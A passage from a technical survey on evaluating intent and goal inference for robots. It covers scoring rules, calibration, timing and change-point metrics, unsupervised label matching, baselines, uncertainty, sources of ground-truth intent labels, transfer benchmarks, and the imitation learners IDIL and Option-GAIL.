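This gives 0.117 in the example, and tracking blue instead would give the same number because there are only two intents. Some researchers sum the squared errors over all the intents, which doubles the score to 0.234, so scores are comparable only if they use the same version. The one-class score never exceeds 1, so a confident error cannot dominate the overall result.

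The Brier score is less useful when a rare intent matters a lot. Suppose a worker intends to reach into a machine at 1 per cent of time steps, with no visible sign beforehand. An observer can do no better than to assign this intent a probability of 0.01 every time. An observer that always assigns 0.001 understates the danger tenfold, yet its one-class Brier score is less than 1 per cent worse, while its log score is 25 per cent worse.

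An observer gets the best average log score and Brier score by stating the true probability. Suppose people in some situation want red 70 per cent of the time. An observer that states 0.7 gets an average log score of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.21, while one that states 0.99 gets worse scores of 1.39 and 0.29. Both observers have the same accuracy, because both predict red.

Calibration asks something narrower, namely whether the person wants red in about 80 per cent of the cases where the observer states 0.8. To measure it, one sorts the time steps into groups by stated probability. For each group $b$, one compares the average stated probability, $\bar p_b$, with the share of steps at which the person really wanted red, $f_b$:

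$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big| f_b - \bar p_b \big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of steps in the group. Three steps are far too few for this. With more data, though, it would catch the momentum mistake discussed earlier, in which the observer states 0.851 when 0.682 would be right. Accuracy would miss that mistake, because red is the more probable block either way.

An observer can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between intents. If people want red half of the time, an observer that gives red a probability of 0.5 at every step has a calibration error of zero. Errors can also cancel out between people. When the observer gives red a probability of 0.8, one person may always want red and another only 60 per cent of the time, so the observer can appear calibrated across the group while being wrong about both people. Calibration is therefore best read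 alongside the log or Brier score, on which a constant 0.5 does badly.

None of these scores applies to a method that only ranks the intents. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one imitation policy for each goal, then ranks the goals by how closely each policy's actions match the observed ones. The ranking is enough to compute accuracy and $F_1$, but the closeness values aren't probabilities, and the paper leaves calibrated scores to future work.

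### How early the right answer comes

A robot gains little from learning which block a person wanted when the block is already in the person's hand. One way to include time is to compute accuracy after a share $\lambda$ of each recording:

$$\text{Acc}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{R \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat x_R(\lfloor \lambda T_R \rfloor) = x_R\big],$$

where $D$ is the test set, $T_R$ is the length of recording $R$, and $\hat x_R(k)$ is the observer's guess after $k$ actions. This is the formula in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, where the task is to tell what dish somebody is cooking. The formula uses shares because the recordings differ so much in length. Making a sandwich takes 58 actions on average and making brownies takes 111.

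The result is a curve, and a method does better if its curve rises early. The curves of two methods can cross, so a comparison at a single point could favour either method. In one of Elhadad and colleagues' tests with four goals, the policies from behavioural cloning have the highest $F_1$ at 10 and 30 per cent of the trajectory, and those from GAIL have the highest at 20 per cent.

Measuring accuracy at a given percentage of the activity also makes an observer that has to work live look better than it is, because nobody in the kitchen knows when 20 per cent of the cooking is over. That point comes after about 12 actions for the sandwich and 22 for the brownies. A robot designer may care more about accuracy after ten actions, or ten seconds before the person needs the pan.

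"30 per cent observed" can also mean different things. Elhadad and colleagues show the observer the beginning of a trajectory. In *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, the observer sees a subset of the actions from a complete run, as if a sensor had failed now and then. Those actions may include one near the end that reveals the goal, so a high score there is not evidence that the observer recognised the goal early.

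Convergence measures when the observer settles on the right answer for good. For a recording of length $h$ with a single goal $x$, the convergence point is

$$c = \min\{t : \hat x_{t'} = x \text{ for all } t' \ge t\},$$

and $(h-c+1)/h$ is the share of the recording that is left when the observer settles. This rewards stable answers, whereas the share of time that the true goal ranks first rewards being right at any moment. Suppose an observer is right for nine observations and wrong on the tenth. The true goal ranks first 90 per cent of the time, but convergence is zero. An observer that is wrong for the first five observations and right for the last five scores 50 per cent on both.

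The choice of measure can change which method scores best. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) reports both measures. On its harder problems, a pruning heuristic had the best convergence, settling with 23 per cent of the sequence still to come, but combining it with another heuristic ranked the true goal first slightly more often. Convergence is also easy to inflate, because averaging only over recordings in which the observer settles favours a method that fails to settle on the difficult ones.

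Jain and Argall measure the time until assistance starts, which is when the leading goal's margin first passes 30 points. In the red-blue example, that happens after one movement. They compute this time only for correct predictions, so it doesn't measure how often the robot starts early in the wrong direction. In their tests, the method that started helping soonest also stayed too confident in old goals.

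All these measures need adjusting when intents change during the task. A person who takes red, then green, then blue has no single true intent for the observer to infer. The natural fix is to count how many steps the observer needs after each change to infer the new intent.

### Noticing a change of mind

Two observers can be equally accurate but very different to work with. Suppose a person wants red for the first ten steps and blue for the next ten. A late observer names red through step 12 and blue from step 13 on. A flickering observer is right except at step 5, where it names blue, and step 15, where it names red. Each makes two errors in twenty steps, so both are 90% accurate.

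| | Late observer | Flickering observer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per time step | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Changes reported | 1 | 5 |
| Precision of changes, tolerance of two steps | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Recall of changes, tolerance of two steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delay in steps | 2 | 0 |
| Edit score | 100 | 33 |
| Segment $F_1$ at 25 per cent overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 |

To score the changes directly, one pairs each true change with at most one reported change no more than $w$ steps away. Precision is the share of reported changes that are paired, recall is the share of true changes that are paired, and delay is the average gap within the pairs. With $w = 2$, four of the flickering observer's five reports are false alarms. The tolerance $w$ must be small compared with the time between changes. With $w = 2$, an observer that reports a change every fourth step catches every true change without looking at the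 person, and only its precision suffers.

The last two rows of the table come from work on video. The edit score ignores how long each intent lasts and compares only the order. Let $e$ be the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the predicted list of segments into the true one. With $n$ predicted and $m$ true segments, the score is

$$100\left(1 - \frac{e}{\max(n, m)}\right).$$

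The flickering observer's list is red, blue, red, blue, red, blue, which is four deletions away from red, blue. An observer that predicted red for the first step and blue for the other nineteen would score a perfect 100 despite an accuracy of 55 per cent.

Segment $F_1$ also depends on timing. It counts a predicted segment as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with a true segment. The overlap is the number of steps the two share, divided by the number of steps that either covers. Each true segment can be matched only once, so predicting it as several shorter segments creates false positives. Ding and colleagues give 10, 25 and 50 per cent as the usual overlap thresholds. With a low threshold, a prediction can count as correct despite large timing errors, which would matter to a robot about to reach for the same block.

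For these reasons *FIS-OT* (2026), a method for dividing videos into actions without labels, reports segment $F_1$ as well as frame accuracy. It also reports the overlap between prediction and truth, averaged with equal weight for each action, because frame accuracy gives more weight to long actions.

On the three-step example, the observer names red throughout, so it never reports the change to blue. Change scores are all-or-nothing, like accuracy, so its recall for changes is zero even though its probability for blue rose from 0.15 to 0.50 at the right moment.

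### When the learned intents have no names

In a model trained without intent labels, intent "1" may correspond to red, to blue, or to something that nobody had in mind. Suppose such a model produces these counts over ten time steps:

| | Person wanted red | Person wanted blue |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferred intent 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model inferred intent 2 | 5 | 1 |

The same model has an accuracy of 20 per cent if one reads 1 as red and 2 as blue, and 80 per cent if one swaps the names.

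The usual remedy is to try every one-to-one pairing of learned and true intents and keep the best:

$$\max_{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[m(z_t) = x_t],$$

where $z_t$ is the learned intent at step $t$ and $m$ assigns each learned intent a different true one. With ten intents there are 3.6 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without checking them all. One-to-one matching rewards a model whose intents line up singly with the researcher's list. It punishes a model that splits red into "red from the left" and "red from the right", because only one of the two can have the name "red", although a robot could use both.

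Choosing the names with the test labels gives the model an unfair advantage. With two equally likely intents, tossing a coin for each of ten steps and then keeping the better naming gives an average score of 62 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The advantage shrinks as the test set grows, and choosing the names on separate recordings removes it.

The score can rise if the names given to the inferred intents may change from one recording to the next. For example, a person takes red and then blue in one recording, and blue and then red in another. A model infers intent 1 during the first half of each recording and intent 2 during the second. It has learned only to distinguish early from late, regardless of colour. It scores 100 per cent if each recording gets its own naming, but 50 per cent if both share one.

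*TAEC* (2023) scores one method in two ways on a set of instructional videos from YouTube. Its frame accuracy is 46.6 per cent when groups are matched to labels once for all the videos and 67.9 per cent when they are matched again for each video. *Joint Visual-Temporal Embedding for Unsupervised Learning of Actions in Untrimmed Sequences* (2020) explains that scores rise because matching each video separately lets a group change its label between videos. *Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (2024) also warns that per-video matching tends to give much more favourable results. Per-video matching is a fair test of whether a method can divide one recording into parts, but it is the wrong test for intent inference, because a label such as "red" must keep the same meaning each time the robot uses it.

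Normalised mutual information avoids names altogether. It measures how much knowing the learned intent $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the true intent $X$:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\, I(X;Z)}{H(X)+H(Z)}, \qquad I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z) \log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The counts above give 0.26 under either naming, which looks low for a model that can be right 80 per cent of the time. But always naming red would be right 60 per cent of the time and would have an NMI of zero, so the two scores disagree less than they seem to.

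NMI is misleading when a model has many intents. A model that assigns a different intent to each of the ten steps has an NMI of 0.45, higher than the sensible model's 0.26, because the step determines the colour. One-to-one matching gives it 20 per cent, since only two of its ten intents can be matched to a colour.

A third solution is to label a small part of the data. Seo and Unhelkar gave the models in their intent comparison the true intents for 20 per cent of the training trajectories, to tie the learned intents to the real ones. A robot could achieve the resulting accuracy in practice, since the learned intents are named before the test begins. But the labels also helped to train the models, so the score doesn't measure what the models would have found without them. To separate these two uses, one can train without labels first and then use the labelled part only for naming.

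The number of labels needed depends on how clean the groups are. In the ten-step example, naming the intents from one randomly chosen labelled step would swap them two times out of ten, and a swap would give an accuracy of 20 per cent. A majority vote over three labelled steps would swap them about one time in fifteen. Rare intents are harder to name because a small random sample may not include them.

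### What to compare a score with

Seo and Unhelkar set their accuracies beside a uniform random guess, which is right with probability $1/|X|$ for $|X|$ possible intents. That is a low bar if some intents are more common than others. Always naming the most common intent scores

$$\max_x p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of time people spend with intent $x$. With four intents, uniform guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. If people spend 60 per cent of their time on one of the four, naming that one is right 60 per cent of the time, and an observer with an accuracy of 55 per cent has beaten chance while doing worse than a constant. One should pick the constant from the training data, because picking it from the test labels would be another form of peeking.

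The red-blue observer doesn't meet this standard on accuracy, because someone who names red at every step without watching also scores 2/3. The observer does better on the log score, with 0.39. The constant guesser would get 0.64 even if they knew that red was right two thirds of the time and stated that probability at every step. Three steps are too few to prove anything, but an observer and a constant guesser can also tie on accuracy and differ on log score in a large test.

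For reaching tasks, an even more demanding baseline is to pick whichever block is nearest to the hand. This requires no learning. If a trained model can't beat it, the model may have learned little about intent beyond what the hand's position shows.

Online and hindsight scores shouldn't be compared with each other, because hindsight inference has the advantage of seeing the rest of the recording, which no robot can do while the person is still working. If the model is correct, hindsight does at least as well as online inference on the average log score over many recordings, but it can score worse on a particular one. In the three-step example, the hindsight probabilities of red are 0.731, 0.687 and 0.504, which give a log score of 0.46 and a Brier score of 0.141, both worse than online. Most of the difference comes from the second step, where hindsight lowered the probability of red even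 though the person wanted red.

### How much the score could vary

Suppose 20 people each contribute 100 time steps and an observer is right on 80 per cent of the 2,000. Treating the steps as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 2000} \approx 0.009,$$

and a 95 per cent interval from about 78 to 82 per cent. But neighbouring steps are nearly copies of each other. If the observer wrongly infers red at step 40, it will probably do so at step 41 too, because neither the person's intent nor the evidence has changed much. People also have habits that affect all 100 of their steps.

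A better approach is to compute one accuracy for each person and measure how much these accuracies vary. If their standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error is $0.15/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.034$, nearly four times as large. The interval becomes 73 to 87 per cent, and a rival method at 77 per cent is no longer clearly worse. For scores such as macro-$F_1$, which aren't simple averages, we can draw 20 people at random with replacement, recompute the score on all their recordings, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the score varies.

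People are the right unit to resample if the claim is about people who are new to the observer. If all the recordings come from one person, whole trajectories can be resampled instead, but the result then applies only to that person. When two methods are tested on the same people, it is better to compute the difference for each person first, since some people's intent is harder to infer with any method. Jain and Argall took a similar approach. They tested all their methods with the same 12 participants and used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which accounts for the pairing.

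The figure after a "±" sign often doesn't show how much a score would change with a different group of people. Elhadad and colleagues, for example, report the standard deviation over ten random seeds, with different starting states and initial policies. This shows how much the result depends on chance in training and testing, which matters because a method that works only on some seeds is hard to use. The uncertainty of the mean over the ten seeds is only about a third as large as this standard deviation.

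### Choosing a metric

| Use | Main metric | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot weighs its next move by the probability of each intent | Online log score or Brier score | Calibration error, and the score from stating the base rates |
| A robot helps only when it is sure | Shares of time confidently right, uncertain and confidently wrong | Time until help starts, including help towards the wrong goal |
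| A robot has to act before the person finishes | Accuracy by time elapsed or share observed | Convergence, with a count of recordings that never settle |
| A monitor watches for a rare, dangerous intent | Recall and precision for that intent | How common the intent is in the test set and in real use |
| A robot adapts when people change their minds | Precision, recall and delay of reported changes | Online accuracy per time step |
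| A researcher annotates finished recordings | Hindsight accuracy per time step | Segment $F_1$, and accuracy from naming the most common intent |
| A researcher studies what a model learned without labels | Accuracy under one matching for all recordings | NMI, and the number of learned intents |

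## True labels of intent, and tests that need none

The examples above assumed a correct record of what the person wanted. No sensor produces such a record, so researchers have to construct one, and how they do so affects the score.

Suppose a person heads for the red block for eight steps, changes their mind, and spends twelve more steps fetching the blue one. One researcher asks the person at steps 1, 6, 11 and 16 which block they want, and uses each answer as the label until the next question. Another watches the recording afterwards and labels every step with the block the person took.

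| Source of the labels | Labels | Score of a perfect observer | Score of always naming blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real intent | red for 8 steps, blue for 12 | 100% | 60% |
| Asking every five steps | red for 10, blue for 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Reading off the outcome | blue for 20 | 60% | 100% |

With outcome labels, an observer that ignores the change of mind scores higher than one that detects it. Bad labels can therefore reverse a ranking as well as lower scores.

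### Scripted experts

Labels of intent contain no errors if the researcher programs the demonstrator. For the landmark task, Seo and Unhelkar programmed an expert that picks an unvisited landmark and moves towards it. The chosen landmark is a variable in the program, so they know its value at every step.

Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, did the same for teams of two. Their Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL) learns a policy and intent dynamics for each team member. In one task, Movers, two agents carry three boxes to a flag on a 7×7 grid, and a box moves only if both agents lift it and walk the same way. In the other, Cleanup, they carry bags, which one agent can carry alone. An agent's intent is where it means to pick up or drop something next. Seo and Unhelkar gave each intent its own reward function, calculated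 the long-run value of every action, and had the agents choose higher-value actions more often.

The drawback is that the script tends to be built on the learner's own assumptions. The list of intents is complete, each intent starts at a definite step, and the agents choose actions by the same rule as in the model. A good score shows that the algorithm can recover this structure when it exists, but it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would work on people.

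A high score on scripted data may also depend little on the learned policy. In one comparison, Seo and Unhelkar supplied the true intent dynamics, which in BTIL depend on the state and the agents' actions. They included a baseline policy that gives every action the same probability under every intent, so the action likelihoods cancel and the policy contributes nothing to the inference. The baseline still recovered Alice's intent at 71 per cent of time steps in Movers and 82 per cent in Cleanup. Its score in Movers was slightly better than the 68 per cent for behavioural cloning with labelled intents. Without the true dynamics, the baseline's accuracy fell to 28 per cent in Movers and 22 per cent in Cleanup.

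### Participants with an assigned goal

Researchers can use real human movement and still know the intent if they tell people what to aim for. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, filmed 96 demonstrations in a mock kitchen. A person had to cook soup or spam, with a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box in the way. Moving that object to a new place was part of the goal in half of the 24 tasks, while in the rest the person moved it only to get past. The two cases can look much the same on video, but the researchers know which is which because they assigned the goal.

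An assigned goal is a true label of intent only if the participant understood it. Assigning goals also removes much of the difficulty of inferring intent, because people with instructions have less reason to hesitate or change plans. Participants who know they are demonstrating may also exaggerate their actions. Huang and colleagues assume that demonstrators are trying to communicate the goal clearly, which someone cooking alone has no reason to do. Accuracy on such recordings is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary kitchen.

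### Participants who report their intent

The human labels for Movers come from the participants themselves. Seo and Unhelkar recruited 33 people, who played Alice in a web browser with a scripted Rob. After a tutorial and two practice sessions, each person played two recorded sessions of Movers, giving 66 recordings that averaged 68.1 steps. IDIL's experiments reuse these recordings, 44 for training and 22 for testing.

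Participants had to select a destination every five steps, or sooner if a box changed state. Until they did, a translucent layer covered the game and disabled the action buttons. The game marked the selected destination with a red circle and let participants pick up or drop a box only there. They could also change the destination at any other time by pressing a button. On average, participants made 14.9 selections per recording, or one every 4.6 steps.

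The pick-up rule is a clever safeguard, because someone who marks the wrong box can't lift the one they want. But the rule has no effect until the person reaches a box. A participant who clicks on any box to dismiss the prompt, and corrects the choice later, loses almost nothing. So the labels are most trustworthy at pick-up, when the intent is obvious anyway, and less so on the way there.

Labels of intent can also be out of date. If people change their minds at random moments between prompts and don't press the button, the old label stays for about two steps on average. Three such changes in a typical recording would make about 9 per cent of its labels wrong. After training on fully labelled recordings, BTIL disagreed with 14 per cent of the labels in Movers, and some of that disagreement could come from errors in the labels.

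Interruptions may also change behaviour. Someone who has to name a destination fifteen times a session, and then sees it circled in red, will probably plan more deliberately and stick to the plan. That would make intent easier to infer than in uninterrupted play. Recording some sessions without prompts and comparing the movements would show how large the effect is.

Asking after the task avoids the interruption but relies on memory. The person in the example above is now holding the blue block and may sincerely report having wanted it all along. Replaying the recording can help them remember the switch, but it also shows them the outcome again. Even with a good memory, few people could identify the exact step at which they changed their mind.

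### Outside annotators

The RW4T dataset contains much more information about each participant, but its intent labels come from someone other than the participant. In *RW4T Dataset*, Orlov Savko, Qian and colleagues (2024) had 20 people deliver medical kits in a simulated disaster area with the help of a drone. Each person completed five trials of two and a half minutes, producing 100 recordings. The dataset includes states, actions, eye movements, pupil size, heart rate and breathing. Every 75 seconds, the task paused and participants rated their workload, trust in the robot and engagement from 1 to 5.

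None of these questions asked about intent. Orlov Savko and colleagues added the intent labels by hand, based on the rescue locations that the participant had visited. Labelling by hand avoids extra interruptions, which they note can be intrusive and hinder performance. But if a participant starts towards a location and turns back, there is no visit to base a label on. The drone failed 30 per cent of the time, so participants often had good reason to change plans halfway.

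Outcome labels also make hindsight inference too easy. A program that sees the complete recording can look up the next location visited, just as the annotator did, and score close to 100 per cent without any model of behaviour. With these labels, online inference still tests whether the observer can forecast the next stop. A robot could use that forecast, even though the next stop isn't always what the person currently wants.

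The assigned goals in the kitchen study give some idea of how misleading outcomes can be. Huang and colleagues tested a method that treats everything true in the final frame as part of the goal. It found 98 per cent of the intended results, but only 31 per cent of what it found was intended, and it never recovered a goal exactly. These figures overstate the problem for human annotators, who would ignore objects that nobody had touched. A method that counts only changes the person made is a fairer comparison. Of the results it found, 74 per cent were intended, and it recovered the exact goal 24 per cent of the time.

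Their own method looks for wasted effort. Suppose the cracker box ends up in the storage area and also out of the bowl's way. For each possible aim $g$ that the movement achieves, the method compares the cost of the path taken, $C$, with the cost of the cheapest path that would have achieved it, $C^*(g)$:

$$P(\text{path} \mid g) \propto \exp\big[C^*(g) - C\big].$$

Suppose the storage area begins 10 cm away, clearing the bowl's path requires moving the box 30 cm, and the person moves it 30 cm. If each 10 cm counts as one unit, the exponent is $1 - 3 = -2$ for storage and $3 - 3 = 0$ for clearing the way. The movement therefore favours clearing the way by a factor of about seven. With this reasoning, the method recovered the exact goal in 47 per cent of cases. An annotator could use the same clue, but only if demonstrators move efficiently and can see the scene clearly.

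Eye movements might help annotators find the moment when an intent changes, because people often look at an object before reaching for it. *MoGaze* (Kratzer, Bihlmaier and colleagues, 2020) recorded 180 minutes of movement with 1,627 pick-and-place actions, and found that gaze strongly predicts intent. But people also look at things they don't want. And if annotators use gaze to set the labels, an observer that also receives gaze as input has an unfair advantage.

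### Achieving the same aim in a changed scene

A researcher can avoid labelling each step by testing what the learner does with a demonstration. If the learner has inferred that the person wants a full cup, it should be able to fill one from a tap when the teapot is missing.

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this idea. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to achieve the same goal in its own scene. In one example, the person makes tea with a tea bag. At level L0, the robot has the same objects in the same places. At L1, the tea bag has moved. At L2, the robot has loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag. At L3, it has only matcha powder, which it has to mix into the water rather than steep.

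Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, in fifteen variants, in simulation, and four of those models on real robots as well. Ten volunteers watched the demonstration beside two anonymous attempts in the same scene, without knowing the level. They judged whether each attempt succeeded, rated it from 0 to 10, and chose the better one. They made 15,000 comparisons in simulation and 5,000 on real robots. Only one volunteer judged each comparison, and Zhou and colleagues don't yet report how often the volunteers agree.

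The table shows the average success of the four models on real robots. Here "new tasks" are missing from the models' main training data.

| Level | Change in the robot's scene | Trained tasks | New tasks, after ten robot demonstrations each | New tasks, human video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| L1 | same objects, rearranged | 55% | 42% | 21% |
| L2 | different object of the same kind | 54% | 39% | 17% |
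| L3 | object with a different function | 39% | 29% | 22% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance collapses at L3, and call functional substitution the decisive barrier to imitating intent. The first two columns of results show a clear drop. But in their abstract they attribute the pattern to all nine models, and the simulated results look different. On trained tasks in simulation, success was lowest at L2 (48 per cent) and rose to 63 per cent at L3. They explain that the simulated L2 scenes also switch which arm does the task, and that the limited range of simulated objects and movements distorts the L3 results.

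The drop at L3 is also uneven across models. On new tasks after ten demonstrations, XSkill fell from 56 per cent at L2 to 29 per cent, while the other three models fell only from about 33 to 29. On trained tasks, XSkill lost six points and the others lost about eighteen. There was no drop when the models had only the human video.

That last column is the best test of intent. Each task has only one substitution per level, and the models' training data include robot demonstrations of it, so a robot that has practised mixing matcha after watching someone steep tea may have memorised the pairing. Only a new task with no robot demonstrations rules this out, and success rates there were low. No model exceeded 13 per cent in simulation, and XSkill reached 29 per cent on real robots with human judges.

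One result is evidence against reading these failures as failures to infer intent. Instead of watching the video, the model $\pi_{0.5}$ receives a written description, checked by a person, that includes the demonstrator's underlying intent. On real robots, its success rate on new tasks without robot demonstrations was still only about 4 per cent. A robot can therefore have the right intent in words and still fail to grasp the kettle or plan the movement. An inference score would separate failures to infer intent from failures to carry it out, which a transfer score combines.

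Transfer tests whether a learner represents what the person wants done, which inference accuracy does not. A learner can learn that a leftward movement means "red" without representing the person's goal for the red block. Its accuracy would be perfect, but it would have no basis for acting if the block were replaced by a red cup. Transfer also doesn't require the person's aim to come from a fixed list. But it scores the aim of a whole demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the learner noticed that the person changed their mind at step nine.

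Transfer tests still depend partly on human judgements about intent. The designers decide that matcha is an acceptable substitute for tea, and the evaluators decide what the demonstrator intended. A robot can also succeed without understanding the video if the scene in front of it suggests only one sensible task. A useful check is to show the robot the wrong video. If it still fills the cup, it wasn't relying on the demonstration.

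Huang and colleagues tried transfer on a smaller scale. Their robot received a goal inferred from the mock kitchen and carried it out in a real one. The demonstrator had moved a sugar box out of the way, but the robot left its own sugar box alone because it wasn't blocking anything. They present this as an illustration and give no success rate.

### Comparing a learned reward with a known one

Some imitation learners, including IQ-Learn, also produce a reward function. If the demonstrator is a program with a known reward, a researcher can compare the learned reward with the known one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. One function might give 10 points for removing a block. Another might give 20, plus a small bonus for moving the hand closer to a block and an equivalent penalty for moving it away. If the extra rewards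 have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ depends only on the state, they cancel over a complete run except for a constant set by the starting state. The same policies are then best under both functions.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

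$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Extra payments of the form above drop out. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions, which removes differences of scale, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

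EPIC draws its random states without regard to what can happen in the task, so impossible transitions can affect the result. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of distances that can account for the task's dynamics. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the average behaviour of a fixed reference policy. It then rescales the functions to the same size and measures the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

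A small distance is evidence that the learner would pursue the right things even in situations that no demonstrator encountered. Inference accuracy can't establish this because it covers only the recordings in the test set. But the reward for a whole task may not reveal the current intent, as the landmark task showed, so comparing a separate reward for each intent would be more informative. Seo and Unhelkar's scripted team members have such rewards, and because IDIL uses IQ-Learn, one could extract a learned reward for each intent to compare with them. Human demonstrators have no known reward to compare, and a game's points are a poor substitute because a player may also care about finishing quickly or not annoying a teammate.

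Seo and Unhelkar made a similar comparison with policies. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between BTIL's learned policies and the scripted ones, and the share of time steps where the inferred intent was wrong. In Cleanup, with the true intent dynamics supplied, they added 180 unlabelled recordings to 20 labelled ones. The divergence fell from 0.20 to 0.07 for Alice and from 0.19 to 0.04 for Rob, but the inference errors stayed at 9 and 4 per cent. Accuracy didn't change even though the policies had improved a great deal, because much of the inference already came from the true dynamics.

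### Diversity of generated behaviour

A researcher can also use a generative model to produce new behaviour and compare it with the demonstrations. Seo and Unhelkar did this by eye for IDIL, fixing each intent in turn and plotting the resulting paths in the three-landmark task. They judged that each intent led to a different landmark. This is a sensible first check, but another person might judge borderline plots differently.

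For the block task, a simple numerical measure compares how often each order of removal occurs:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{o} \big|p(o) - q(o)\big|,$$

where $p(o)$ is the share of demonstrations with order $o$ and $q(o)$ is the share of generated runs. The measure is 0 if the shares match and 1 if the two sets have no order in common. If people use all six orders equally often, a model that always takes red, green and blue in that sequence scores 0.83. With more options, the researcher needs a coarser comparison. Five landmarks allow 120 orders, so most of them can't appear in 50 test demonstrations, and it makes more sense to compare which landmark comes first.

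The generated runs should complete the task and vary in the same proportions as the demonstrations. Variety alone isn't enough, since random hand movements produce plenty of it.

This test can expose a fault that doesn't show up in a model's accuracy. Suppose the model's intent dynamics almost never select the blue block. When it observes someone moving steadily towards that block, the evidence from the actions can outweigh the error in the dynamics, so the model infers the right intent. But when it generates behaviour, it hardly ever goes for blue first. An engineer who used it to simulate customers or co-workers would get a badly skewed population.

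A perfect match doesn't show that a model represents intent, though. If each action removes a whole block, an ordinary policy that chooses evenly among the remaining blocks also scores 0.

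## IDIL and what its scores showed

Before Seo and Unhelkar introduced IDIL, other researchers had built imitation learners with a hidden variable for what the demonstrator is pursuing. IDIL has the same two-part model as one of these, Option-GAIL, and differs mainly in how it trains that model.

### From one code per recording to a changing intent

In 2017, Yunzhu Li and colleagues extended GAIL with a method called InfoGAIL, which gives each recording a single hidden code, $c$. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. Nothing in GAIL itself stops the policy from ignoring the code, so InfoGAIL adds a network, $q(c \mid \tau)$, that guesses the code from a generated run $\tau$. It then rewards the policy for runs whose code is easy to guess. As Sharma, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018), this raises a lower bound on the mutual information between code and run:

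$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c \mid \tau)\big] + H(c) \le I(c;\tau).$$

In the block task, the code might come to mean "red first" for an entire recording, so it couldn't represent a change of mind partway through.

Sharma and colleagues therefore gave each time step its own code, $c_t$. But a network that guesses $c_t$ from the complete run relies on movements that haven't happened yet, and a robot choosing its next subtask doesn't have those. Their method replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only what the past reveals:

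$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t})\big] + H(c) \le I(\tau \to c),$$

where $\tau_{1:t}$ ends with the current state. In practice, they first train an encoder that picks the current code from the current state and the previous code, together with a decoder that predicts the action. They then fix the encoder and train the policy as in GAIL.

Such an encoder is closer to intent dynamics than to the Bayesian update described earlier, because it doesn't receive the action the person has just taken. If two people's hands are in the same place and one moves left, the encoder gets that information only through the next state. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the method's return was 5,084, compared with 4,858 for GAIL and 1,550 for the encoder and decoder alone. Sharma and colleagues describe their returns as comparable to GAIL's and the division into subtasks as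 the added benefit.

Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, object to training in two stages because the rule for choosing subtasks stays fixed while the policy improves, so the two never adapt to each other. Their method, Option-GAIL, trains both together. Its low-level policy, equivalent to $\pi$, depends on the state and the current option. Its high-level policy, equivalent to $\zeta$, depends on the state and the previous option. The method alternates between inferring the demonstrator's options with the Viterbi algorithm and training both policies against a classifier that receives the state, the action, and the current and previous options.

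Jing and colleagues include the options because matching states and actions alone would leave the solution ambiguous, and they prove that the extended occupancy measure belongs to only one pair of policies. They also argue that their model needs no extra information term to tie options to behaviour, but *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) puts a directed-information term back into a similar model. Seo and Unhelkar cite that paper but don't include it in their comparison.

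### How IDIL learns

IDIL keeps Option-GAIL's alternation but removes the classifier. It starts with an untrained policy and untrained intent dynamics, then repeats four steps:

1. It infers the intents in every unlabelled recording with the Viterbi algorithm, using the current model. Recordings that came with true labels keep them.
2. It lets the current model attempt the task and stores the resulting states, intents and actions.
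3. It updates the policy, $\pi$.
4. It updates the intent dynamics, $\zeta$.

To update the policy, IDIL treats the state and the current intent as one enlarged state. "Hand in the middle, wants red" and "hand in the middle, wants blue" are then different states, so an ordinary imitation learner can learn a different action for each.

The update of the intent dynamics uses the same method, so learning how people switch intents becomes another ordinary imitation problem. The situation is now the state plus the previous intent, such as "green and blue left, was fetching red", and the "action" is the choice of the next intent.

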